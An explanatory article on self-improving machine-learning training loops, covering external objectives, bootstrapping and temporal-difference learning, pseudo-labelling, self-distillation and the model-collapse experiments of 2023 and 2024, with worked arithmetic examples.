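# Self-improving training loops and whether they need an external objective

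## What a self-improving training loop is and what counts as an external objective

In a self-improving training loop, a machine-learning model helps produce its own training material. A developer gets better outputs from the current model than it gives on the first try, trains it to give those outputs directly, and then repeats the process with the new model. Getting the better outputs takes extra effort, such as searching through many possibilities, taking a vote among repeated answers, breaking the problem into parts, or having the model criticize its own work. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned this way, and developers now apply similar loops to language models, the systems behind chatbots.

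Self-improving loops are appealing partly because expert-written training data is expensive and hard to scale, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. They add that human feedback may become less informative as models approach human ability.

Expert iteration, the general method behind AlphaGo Zero, relies on an external score, such as who won the game. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a close relative, iterated amplification, that has no external score. With nothing outside the loop to mark answers as right or wrong, the model may learn its own mistakes more thoroughly in each round.

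### Models, training and reward

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given a text, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. To get an answer, a program draws a continuation at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the outputs are often actions, such as moves in a game.

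Training changes a model's parameters so that some outputs become more probable and others less. In supervised learning, the developer supplies inputs and the desired output for each, and training makes those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead supplies a reward, a number that scores each output the model produces, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

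Ground truth is the correct answer as determined by the world or the rules of the task, regardless of anyone's estimate. For example, the ground truth for 17 × 24 is 408. A reward does not always depend on ground truth. A reward for answering 408 does, but a reward for sounding confident will train a model to sound more confident whether or not it becomes more accurate.

### The loop in general form

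Write M_t for the model after t rounds. Each round has two steps.

The improvement step, A, is a slow procedure that turns the current model's outputs into better ones. Distillation, D, trains a model to produce directly what the improvement step produced. Together they give

M_{t+1} = D(A(M_t)).

A(M_t) is the model plus the search, vote or decomposition built around it, and it can take far more computation to run than the model alone. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 steps of search to pick a move, and distillation then trains the network to predict the result of that search in a single pass. In the next round, the search starts from the improved network and so produces better results, which give the network a new and harder target.

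The process reaches a fixed point when D(A(M)) = M, meaning that the improvement step no longer changes anything that distillation can pick up. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Paul Christiano, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero as applying a policy improvement operator and converging towards a fixed point of that operator, whereas ordinary reinforcement learners optimise a given reward function. The hope was that a different operator could be used for tasks where nobody can write down a good reward. But a model can be at a fixed point and still give a wrong answer, if the improvement step has no way to change it.

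The loop therefore works only if A makes outputs better, which requires a standard for "better". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement so that some evaluator always determines what counts as an improvement. The evaluator may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a human rater, another model or the model being trained.

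### Three loops for one sum

Suppose a developer asks a model for 17 × 24 a hundred times. It answers 408 thirty times, 398 forty-five times, and something else twenty-five times. Here are three ways to build a training loop on that model.

The developer could check each answer with a calculator and keep only those that match. If π(y) is the model's probability of answering y, and a(y) is 1 when the calculator agrees and 0 when it does not, then the kept answers follow the distribution

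q(y) = π(y)a(y) / Σ π(y′)a(y′).

For y = 408 this is 0.30 / 0.30, or 1. Training on the kept answers pushes the model towards 408 every time. This loop relies on the calculator being right, on the developer having entered the same problem, and on the model sometimes producing 408, because a filter cannot keep an answer that never appears. The calculator also checks only the final number. A written solution could claim that 17 × 20 = 330 and 17 × 4 = 68, add the two wrongly, and still end in 408. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a solution reaches the correct answer of 45 although one of its lines reads 9 × 5 = 50. A filter on final answers keeps that solution, and the model then trains on the faulty line.

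Without a calculator, the developer could keep the most common answer, which is 398. The model would then train on 398 and give it more often in the next round. Over repeated rounds, agreement among the answers would climb from 45% towards 100% while accuracy fell from 30% towards zero. If the model had instead given 408 forty-five times and 398 thirty times, the same procedure would have taught it the right answer. Voting reinforces whichever answer starts out ahead, so it works only when that answer is correct.

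The last option is to split the problem. The developer has the model answer 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, gets 340 and 68, has the model add them, and trains it to answer 408 to the original question in a single step. The loop doesn't check 408 against anything. It relies on the rule that 17 × (20 + 4) equals 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, and on the model getting both smaller products and the addition right. If the model answers 78 for 17 × 4, it will train on 418 and the loop won't detect the error. But splitting can reach an answer that the model never gives when asked directly, which neither the filter nor the vote can do. Once the model can answer 17 × 24 in a single step, it can also use that product as a part of 317 × 24.

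### Where outside information can enter

The voting loop and the splitting loop both lack a calculator, but neither is sealed off from the world. Information from outside can reach a loop at five places:

- The initial training data. A language model has read a great deal of human arithmetic before the first round starts, which is why 408 turns up at all.
- The set of problems. Someone decides what the model practises on. Christiano and colleagues make this the system designer's job in iterated amplification. The questions have to cover the ones people care about and also every subquestion that comes up along the way, and the mix determines how the model divides its capacity among them.
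- The score. A calculator, a win at Go or a human rating tells the loop something about each output after the model has produced it.
- The procedure that combines answers. The rule for splitting 24 into 20 and 4 holds real knowledge about multiplication, and it can come from a person.
- Facts looked up during the process. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues set aside certain "primitive questions", to which the correct answer comes straight from the problem data and not from the model. A printed multiplication table would do the same job for the splitting loop.

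It is hard to tell from the word "self-improving" which of these a method uses. Yang and colleagues define self-improvement by the absence of continuous human supervision, and they expressly allow teacher models, verifiers and automated evaluators inside the loop. By that definition the calculator loop is also self-improving, because no person has to mark the answers.

### External objective and external information

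An external objective is a reward function or a set of correct answers that someone has fixed independently of the model being trained. It determines how the model's outputs are scored, and nothing the model learns can change that scoring.

The idea is old in reinforcement learning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a set of study notes that follows Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, treats the computation of rewards as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the agent's body, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. By this test, a scoring program on the same computer as the model is external, while a score computed with the model's current parameters is a self-generated reward and doesn't count as external.

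An external objective can be wrong. A calculator with a faulty key is still an external objective, and so is a frozen copy of last year's model that grades this year's answers. Both stay fixed while the model changes, which rules out problems caused by a shifting standard, but the model can still learn to give wrong answers that the grader accepts.

External information is a wider category than external objectives, covering anything that reaches the loop by any of the five routes above, whether or not it judges outputs. Iterated amplification shows why the two need separate names. When Christiano and colleagues write that their method has no external objective, they mean that no reward function or answer key defines a good answer. The goal lies in how a human breaks up questions and combines the answers. The method still takes in outside information through the choice of questions, the decompositions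 and the primitive questions. Christiano and colleagues also explain that with a ground-truth measure of quality, no human would need to propose decompositions, and an AI could search for whatever predictor scored best. OpenAI's announcement of the method says that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one up.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026) define an external signal more formally in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. They call a signal external if it influences which outputs the loop keeps or amplifies and is not determined by the model's current output distribution alone. Verifiers, environments, frozen judges and fixed written rubrics all qualify, but a majority vote does not, because the model's own probabilities determine it.

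Let X stand for the structure of the real task and Z_t for the state of the model at round t. The mutual information I(X; Z_t) measures how much the model's state reveals about the task. If the loop has no external signal, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

Reprocessing cannot create information about the task, so the model never comes to contain more of it than it had. With an external signal S the ceiling rises:

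I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The added term is the information S provides about the task beyond what the model already contains. Li and colleagues conclude that loops without such a signal typically degrade, because sampling and optimisation lose a little information each time. This conclusion goes further than the inequality, which limits the information a model contains but not how well the model uses it. For example, a model that can calculate 17 × 20, 17 × 4 and their sum has all the information needed to get 17 × 24 = 408, but may still output 398 when it answers in one step. Training it on the answer it reaches by splitting up the problem would raise its score without adding any information about arithmetic. So a closed loop may still improve a model, up to a limit set by what the model contained at the start.

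A good deal of disagreement about self-improvement comes from confusing these two categories. Chen and colleagues describe improvement against a fixed external evaluator as convergent. They call open-ended loops, which also modify the criteria of improvement and have no fixed external anchor, "divergent in principle". Someone who takes "no external objective" to mean "no anchor" will expect iterated amplification to diverge, while someone who counts a human's decompositions as an anchor will expect it to stay on track as long as those decompositions are sound. They disagree about whether information that never judges an answer can substitute for a score, and the definitions alone do not settle that.

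### Drift, collapse and plateau

Drift is movement over rounds away from the intended task or goal, whether or not the training score keeps rising. For example, the voting loop drifts when it settles on 398, even though agreement, its measure of success, improves. Li and colleagues describe a less artificial case from their ongoing work. They trained a judge model to infer what a user wanted and decide whether a response complied, and they used its earlier verdicts as training signal for the next round. The judge accepted fewer responses every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses stayed the same. Each critique looked plausible on its own. Li and colleagues give no figures, so this is an illustration more than a measurement, but it shows how hard drift can be to notice from within the loop.

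Collapse is an end state in which a model's outputs lose their variety or stop depending on the input. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes an extreme case from earlier research, in which models trained for a long time on their own majority answers learned to ignore the question and give a fixed template answer. A model that answers 408 to every question has collapsed, but always answering 408 to 17 × 24 is not collapse, because that question has only one right answer.

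Other writers use "collapse" more loosely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on "model collapse" and found eight definitions, some of which count any rise in error. They also show why drift and collapse should have separate names. If someone fits a bell curve to data, draws new data from the curve, and repeats the process with the new data, the curve's width shrinks towards zero, which is collapse, and its centre wanders away from the true one, which is drift. The expected error grows without limit because of the drift, not the collapse.

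A plateau is milder, because improvement stops but nothing degrades. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) tests for one by dividing each round's gain by the amount of data added, smoothing the result, and checking whether every value in the last few rounds falls below a small threshold. The paper warns that a flat line may mean that the model has nothing left to gain, or only that the chosen measure is no longer informative. Internal measures are especially poor guides to whether a model is still improving. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a closed self-training loop's scores on outside tests barely changed, while the loop remained perfectly consistent with the evidence it had accepted.

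A plateau also may not last. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one self-training loop for fifteen rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and only started to decline at round 9, so a run that ended at round 8 would have seemed to show a harmless plateau.

These terms let us state the question about self-improving loops fairly exactly. In a loop M_{t+1} = D(A(M_t)) where A uses no external objective, what does A use to tell better outputs from worse, and is that enough to bring the model closer to the intended task over many rounds, or at least to leave it on a plateau, without drift or collapse?

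## Bootstrapping: learning from one's own estimates

Bootstrapping means updating an estimate, or a whole model, towards targets that depend on its current estimates. Reinforcement learning has used it for decades, and researchers have worked out in some detail when it leads to the right answer and when it fails. Self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own guesses about unlabelled data, raises many of the same problems but has no reward signal.

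### Learning from the next prediction

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) describes how to learn by comparing each prediction with the next one, rather than with the final outcome. Suppose a forecaster predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method raises the prediction for days like Monday without waiting to see whether it rains. Tuesday's forecast is also a guess, but it draws on an extra day of observations.

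In reinforcement learning, the thing to predict is usually future reward. A state is a situation the agent can be in, such as a position in a board game, and its value is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy. The simplest temporal-difference method keeps an estimate V(s) for each state and makes this update after each step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

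Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received on the way. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. The step size α, a small positive number, sets how far the estimate moves. If V(s) is 5, V(s′) is 1, r is 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the target r + γV(s′) is 0.9 and V(s) moves from 5 to 4.59.

In the target r + γV(s′), the reward r comes from the environment, while γV(s′) comes from the agent's own estimates and may be badly wrong. A method that doesn't bootstrap waits until the end of the game and uses only the rewards the agent received.

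Sutton shows that the two approaches are ends of a scale. The gap between Monday's prediction and Saturday's weather equals the sum of the day-to-day changes in between, so a method can learn from those changes and still make the same total correction. A setting called λ controls how much each change affects earlier predictions, and a prediction k steps back gets a weight of λ^k. At λ = 1, the total correction for each sequence is the same as when learning from the final outcome. At λ = 0, each prediction learns only from the next one, which is the update above.

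Bootstrapping saves memory, because the program doesn't have to store every prediction until the outcome is known. The program can also learn more from the same experience. Suppose a game-playing program goes from a new position to a familiar one, from which it has lost nine times out of ten, and then wins by luck. If it learned from the outcome, it would rate the new position as good, but if it learned from its estimate of the familiar position, it would rate the new one as bad, which is probably right. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next.

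### Why the errors shrink

To see why guesses can correct other guesses, it helps to remove the randomness and update every state at once. The Bellman operator T does this for a fixed policy:

(TV)(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s)V(s′).

R(s) is the average reward on leaving state s, P(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. A sweep applies T once to every state, using the old values on the right-hand side. The true values are the ones that a sweep leaves unchanged.

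Take any two sets of estimates, U and V, and apply a sweep to both. The rewards are the same for each, so they cancel when we subtract:

|(TV)(s) − (TU)(s)| = γ |Σ P(s′|s)[V(s′) − U(s′)]| ≤ γ max |V − U|.

The inequality holds because an average of differences cannot be larger than the largest difference. *CS885 Fall 2022*, a university course on reinforcement learning, gives the same proof in matrix form (Poupart, 2022). If U is the set of true values, each sweep shrinks the largest error in V to at most γ times its previous size, so after k sweeps it is at most γ^k times its original size. With γ = 0.9, it takes 22 sweeps to guarantee a tenfold reduction, and with γ = 0.99 it takes 230.

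Mathematicians call an operator with this property a contraction. Lecture slides from Tulane University use Banach's fixed-point theorem, a general theorem about contractions, to show that only one set of values satisfies the Bellman equation when γ is below 1, and that repeated sweeps approach it from any starting point. The one-step update's estimates also converge to the true values if the agent keeps a separate entry for every state, keeps visiting every state, and reduces α at a suitable rate.

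For example, suppose that state A always leads to state B with no reward, and B always leads to the end with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Suppose both estimates start at 5:

| | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 |
| After one sweep | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 1 |
| After two sweeps | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 1 |

B's estimate is right after one sweep because its target contains only the reward. A's is still wrong because its target used B's old value of 5. The second sweep updates A using B's correct value. In a longer chain, the correction would move back one state per sweep.

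### Consistency without a reward

Suppose two states, C and D, lead only to each other, with no reward and γ = 1. The Bellman equation requires only that V(C) = V(D). The true values are both 0, but any other equal pair, such as 5 and 5, also satisfies the equation. If both estimates start at 5, they stay there, and the temporal-difference error is zero at every step. If they start at 3 and 7, they swap values on each sweep.

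Setting γ to 0.9 would leave only one consistent answer, which the reward determines. With a reward of 0 at every step, the estimates would fall from 5 to 4.5, then 4.05, and approach 0. If every step gave a reward of 1 instead, the same sweeps would lead to 10, because 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. The rewards cancel out of the contraction proof, so convergence is guaranteed for any rewards, including ones that describe the wrong task. We therefore need the reward, not just agreement among the agent's estimates, to know what those estimates should be.

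So far the policy has stayed fixed. To improve it, the agent can look one step ahead from each state and choose the action with the highest expected r + γV(s′). By the policy improvement theorem, if V is correct for the old policy, the new policy's expected return will be at least as high from every state, and higher from some states unless the old policy was already optimal. Q-learning combines evaluation and improvement. It estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, using the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Christiano and colleagues describe expert iteration as closely analogous to this update.

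However, taking a maximum over one's own estimates introduces a new source of error. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the agent's estimates of them are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The larger estimate is −1 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise, so it averages +0.5. The agent tends to pick whichever action it has overestimated and then passes the overestimate back to earlier states.

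### When bootstrapping diverges

The guarantees above assume a table with a separate entry for each state. Go has far too many positions for a table, so a program has to estimate values with a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters all states share. Correcting the value of one state then changes the values of others.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a program has a single parameter, w, and estimates the value of one state as w and of a second as 2w. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself forever. There is no reward, so both true values are 0, and the program could represent them perfectly by setting w = 0. Let γ be 0.9 and let w start at 10, which gives estimates of 10 and 20.

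Looking one step ahead gives both states a target of 0.9 × 20 = 18. The largest error has fallen from 20 to 18, just as the contraction proof promises. But the program can't store 18 and 18, because the second estimate must be twice the first. If it chooses the w that minimises the total squared error,

(w − 18)² + (2w − 18)²,

it gets w = 10.8, and its estimates become 10.8 and 21.6. Both are further from the truth than when it started. Each round multiplies w by 1.08, so after a hundred rounds w is about 22,000.

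In the general loop M_{t+1} = D(A(M_t)), the lookahead is the improvement step A and refitting w is the distillation step D. The improvement step reduced the largest error to 18, but distillation raised it to 21.6. So the whole loop can fail to converge even if the improvement step always helps.

The failure needs three ingredients, which researchers call the deadly triad:

- Function approximation. The two states share a parameter. With separate entries, the estimates would go to 18 and 18, then 16.2 and 16.2, and on towards 0.
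- Bootstrapping. The targets come from the program's own estimates. If it used the rewards that actually arrive, both targets would be 0 and it would set w to 0 immediately.
- Off-policy training. The program trains on a different mix of states from the one its policy would produce. Here it gives the two states equal weight, although an agent that kept going would spend almost all its time in the 2w state. If the program fitted only that state, w would go from 10 to 9, then 8.1, and so on towards 0.

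Removing any one of the three fixes this example. But large problems require function approximation, bootstrapping saves a lot of data and memory, and off-policy training lets an agent learn from old experience or from someone else's. Many practitioners therefore use all three and try to keep training stable.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, used Q-learning to train a neural network to play Atari video games. An update that raises the network's value for one screen tends to raise its value for the next screen too, because the screens look similar. The training target depends on the next screen's value, so it also rises, which leads to another increase. To slow this feedback, they computed the targets from a separate copy of the network, the target network, and updated the copy only after thousands of training steps, so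 the targets stayed fixed between updates. When they removed only the target network, the score fell from about 317 to 241 on Breakout and from about 2,894 to 823 on Seaquest. Many later programs update the copy gradually instead of replacing it all at once.

A target network doesn't remove the underlying problem. In the two-state example, each round already fits w to fixed targets, and the estimates still grow by 8% a round. Freezing the targets for longer would only delay the divergence.

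### Training a classifier on its own labels

In self-training, the target includes no reward at all. A developer typically has a small set of labelled examples, such as photos marked "cat" or "dog", and a much larger set without labels. The developer trains a classifier on the labelled photos, has it label the others, and trains it again on both sets. The classifier's labels are called pseudo-labels.

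Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, gives each unlabelled example the class to which the network currently assigns the highest probability, and then treats that class as the true label. If ŷ is the pseudo-label for an example x, and p(ŷ|x) is the network's probability for it, training minimises

labelled loss + λ × average of −log p(ŷ|x).

The loss measures error, and λ here is the weight on the pseudo-labels (unrelated to Sutton's λ). Lee starts this weight at zero and raises it gradually, so the network's early, unreliable guesses have little influence.

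Suppose the network gives a photo a 60% probability of showing a cat. The pseudo-label is "cat", and training pushes the probability towards 100%, even if the photo shows a dog. If a developer has 100 labelled photos and uses a classifier that is 80% accurate to label 10,000 more, 2,000 of the new labels will be wrong, or twenty for every label that a person supplied.

A common remedy is a confidence threshold, which keeps a pseudo-label only if the network gives it a probability above, say, 95%. This removes many mistakes if the network is usually less confident when it is wrong, but confident mistakes still get through. If most of the labelled dogs were on grass, the network may give a cat on grass a 98% probability of being a dog. The cat passes the threshold as a dog, training strengthens the link between grass and dogs, and more cats on grass pass in the next round. A threshold can also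 skew the training data towards classes that are already easy for the network.

Researchers call this reinforcement of a model's own mistakes confirmation bias. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2020) found that simple pseudo-labelling made networks overfit to their own wrong labels. They reduced the problem by blending pairs of images and their labels, which discourages extreme confidence, and by including a minimum number of human-labelled examples in every training batch. The human labels play a similar role to the reward in temporal-difference learning, because they stay the same when the network changes.

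Another approach is to make the network's task harder than the labeller's. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) takes the pseudo-label from a lightly altered image, such as one flipped or shifted slightly. If the network's confidence is high enough, it is trained to give the same label to a heavily distorted version. This method reached 94.93% accuracy with only 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. It has no outside check on the pseudo-labels, but it does use outside information, because a person chose the distortions knowing, for example, that a cat with altered colours is still a cat.

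Training a language model on its own majority answers applies the same basic idea, with the result of the vote as the pseudo-label.

### When pseudo-labels beat the labeller

A classifier can become more accurate than the labels it learns from, as a small example shows. Suppose six points lie on a line at −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and their true class depends on whether they are negative or positive. A poor labeller puts the boundary at 1.5, so it mislabels the point at 1. We then train a new classifier that finds the average position of each labelled group and puts its boundary halfway between the two averages. The averages are −1.25 and 2.5, so the new boundary is at 0.625, which classifies all six points correctly.

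The pseudo-labels contained no information beyond what the labeller already had. The extra information came from the positions of the unlabelled points, which have a gap in the middle. This helps only if the gap separates the classes. Otherwise, the procedure that corrected a bad labeller can also introduce errors when the labeller is perfect. Suppose the true boundary is at −1.5 and the labeller puts it exactly there. The groups now average −2.5 and 1.25, so the new boundary moves to −0.625 and misclassifies the point at −1. Another round moves the boundary to 0, where it stays.

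*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version of this result. It calls two examples neighbours if small changes, such as the alterations above, can make them nearly the same. It studies a classifier that fits the pseudo-labels as well as it can while giving neighbours the same label, under two main assumptions about the data.

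The first is expansion. If we take any small part of a class and add all its neighbours, the result must be at least c times as large as the part we started with. The other is separation, meaning that few examples have neighbours in a different class. Write μ for the level of overlap between classes. If the labeller gets less than a third of each class wrong and c is above 3, then

new error ≤ [2/(c − 1)] × labeller's error + [2c/(c − 1)] × μ.

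In this formula, c can be no larger than 1 divided by the labeller's highest error rate in any class. For example, if the labeller gets 20% of each class wrong, c is 5, and the classes don't overlap, then the new classifier's error is at most 10%. An overlap of 1% adds 2.5 percentage points to that limit. At c = 3, improvement is no longer guaranteed, even with no overlap.

Expansion matters because it connects mislabelled examples to correctly labelled ones. Suppose 100 cat photos are linked in a chain of neighbours, and the labeller has labelled 20 of them as dogs. A classifier that gives neighbours the same label must label all 100 alike. Labelling them cats contradicts 20 pseudo-labels, while labelling them dogs contradicts 80, so the correct label also fits the pseudo-labels better. But if the 20 mislabelled photos have no neighbours among the other 80, the classifier can match every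 pseudo-label, including the 20 wrong ones, and still give neighbours the same label. And if the labeller had labelled 60 of the linked photos as dogs, the classifier would fit the pseudo-labels best by labelling all 100 as dogs.

The theorem therefore explains how self-training can work, but a developer can't use it to determine whether self-training will work on a particular dataset. Both the labeller's error and the overlap between classes depend on the true labels, which the developer doesn't have for most of the data.

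### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a developer trains a new model of the same size and design on the old model's outputs, often using the same inputs as before. *Born Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) found that the new model can outperform the old one. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) offers an explanation for a class of regression models in which training favours smooth functions. Each round suppresses weak patterns in the data more than strong ones, and weak patterns are more likely to be noise. Suppose each round keeps 90% of a strong pattern and 20% of a weak one. After three rounds, 73% of the strong pattern remains but less than 1% of the weak one, which may well improve predictions. After twenty rounds, only 12% of the strong pattern remains. Mobahi and colleagues likewise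 conclude that a few rounds can reduce overfitting, while further rounds make the model too simple and worsen its performance.

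## Repeated training on unselected outputs

Without its improvement step, a self-improving loop trains each new model on all the outputs generated by the previous one, with no search, voting or checking in between. In the earlier notation, this is M_{t+1} = D(M_t). The model would stay the same if each copy were perfect, but each new model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's possible outputs, so the copy is slightly wrong and the next copy starts from those errors. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

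### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

A bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples shrinks and wanders, and this example shows how fast the decline can be. Suppose the process starts with real data of variance σ², and each generation fits a new curve to n points sampled from the previous one. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which the sample is most probable. Its centre is the sample's average, and its variance is the points' average squared distance from that centre.

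Points in a sample lie a little closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the fitted variance tends to be too small. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, recall the standard result that it averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance. The shortfall recurs in every generation, so

expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/n)^t σ².

With n = 10, about 35% of the variance remains after ten generations. With n = 1,000, it takes almost 700 generations to lose half.

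The centre also moves, because each sample average misses the current centre by a random amount. After t generations, the expected squared distance from the true centre is σ²[1 − (1 − 1/n)^t]. With n = 10, this reaches 65% of σ² after ten generations, which equals the curve's expected loss of variance. In the long run, the curve becomes very narrow and settles in a random place, typically about one original standard deviation from the true centre.

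Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would remove the bias in the variance, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance would still go to zero with probability 1. To see how this can happen when the average variance never falls, suppose each generation multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but one rise and one fall leave only 0.75 of the original variance. Over many generations, the variance shrinks in nearly every run, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average up. In the actual loop with n = 10, a typical run loses about 11% of its variance per generation. With the n − 1 correction, the drift of the centre adds σ²/n to its expected squared error each generation.

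### Rare outputs disappear first

A language model assigns probabilities to separate outputs, and repeated training can reduce some of those probabilities to zero. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the next model trains on 100 of its outputs. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the answer. If training copies the frequencies exactly, the next model then gives that answer a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. An answer with a probability of 30% has almost no chance of vanishing in one generation, but its frequency changes randomly with each generation, and over enough generations all the answers except one disappear.

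Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early model collapse". In "late model collapse", the outputs vary little and bear little resemblance to the original data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses "total collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model puts all its probability on a single token (a word or part of a word).

An answer's frequency doesn't change on average under resampling, so its chance of being the last one left equals its original probability. For 17 × 24, the model gives the correct answer, 408, 30% of the time and 398 45% of the time. After repeated resampling, it would always answer 408 in 30% of runs and always answer 398 in 45% of them, whereas training on the majority answer would lead to 398 every time. Resampling alone therefore doesn't lower the model's accuracy, averaged over runs, but each run ends with a model that is either always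 right or always wrong on that question.

Real training can introduce errors that exact copying does not. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a network may be unable to represent the distribution it is learning, and that the training procedure may favour some solutions over others. Unlike sampling error, these errors don't go away with more data, and they can push every generation in the same direction.

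### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The best-known experiments used models that were already small at the time, and they are now mainly of historical interest. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation on the continuations.

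Performance got worse when none of the original text was kept. The reported loss, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", could mean either the scores or the size of the increase. The loss was minor when a random 10% of the original data was mixed in at each generation. Some of the text also became nonsense. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

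This wasn't quite pure resampling, because the models wrote their continuations with beam search, which looks for high-probability text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of favoring likely text. They trained a series of small models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by larger language models, and had each model write the training set for the next. For a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters, the loss (prediction error on held-out stories) rose from 1.82 to 2.91 over ten generations of ordinary sampling. When they lowered the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes likely words even likelier, the loss reached 9.85.

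Their main question was what happens if the developer keeps the old data. In the experiments above, each synthetic dataset replaced the previous one. In the alternative, the synthetic datasets accumulate alongside the original stories. The same GPT-2 model gave these results with ordinary sampling:

| Training data | Loss of first model | Loss of fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic set only | 1.82 | 2.39 |
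| Latest synthetic set only, but larger each time | 1.82 | 2.18 |
| Original stories and all synthetic sets so far | 1.82 | 1.74 |

A model that accumulates data also trains on more of it, and the middle row controls for that difference. Extra synthetic data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, so keeping the original stories and the earlier datasets must have helped beyond increasing the amount of data. Llama-2 models with up to 126 million parameters showed the same pattern.

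The results were less clear-cut for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces. Replacing the data with each model's outputs eventually produced a model that drew the same face over and over. Adding the outputs to the existing data greatly slowed the decline, but the error still rose gradually, and details such as glasses became rarer.

Alemohammad and colleagues had run similar experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), comparing training only on synthetic images, adding synthetic images to a fixed real set, and bringing in new real images every round. They concluded that a fixed real set only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagree, arguing that the error levelled off at a fairly low value in the one experiment where synthetic images accumulated. Part of the dispute is over definitions, since a model that gets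 worse and then stops getting worse can be described as having either "degraded" or "avoided collapse".

### Why old data helps

In linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data, the growth in error is easy to calculate. If each generation trains only on new synthetic data, and the amount of data stays the same, it adds independent noise to the model. The expected error after k generations is then kE, where E is the first model's expected error.

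If data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise moves the fitted rule by 1/i as much, and since the error is squared, it adds E/i². The total is

E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²),

which Gerstgrasser and colleagues note can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. After 100 generations, replacing the data gives an error of 100E and accumulating it gives 1.63E. Replacing the data with a synthetic set that grows by one batch each time falls in between, at about 5.2E, and keeps rising slowly.

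The error stays lower if the synthetic set grows faster. A bound in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) implies that if each sample is twice as large as the last, the error stays below twice that of the first model. With tenfold growth, it stays at most about 11% above the first model's. But the error can't fall below the first model's, however large the samples are, because none of them corrects the mistakes the first model made when learning from limited real data.

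### Small amounts of synthetic data

Later work studied training on mixtures of real and synthetic data, like those found on the web. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set can fail to improve the model.

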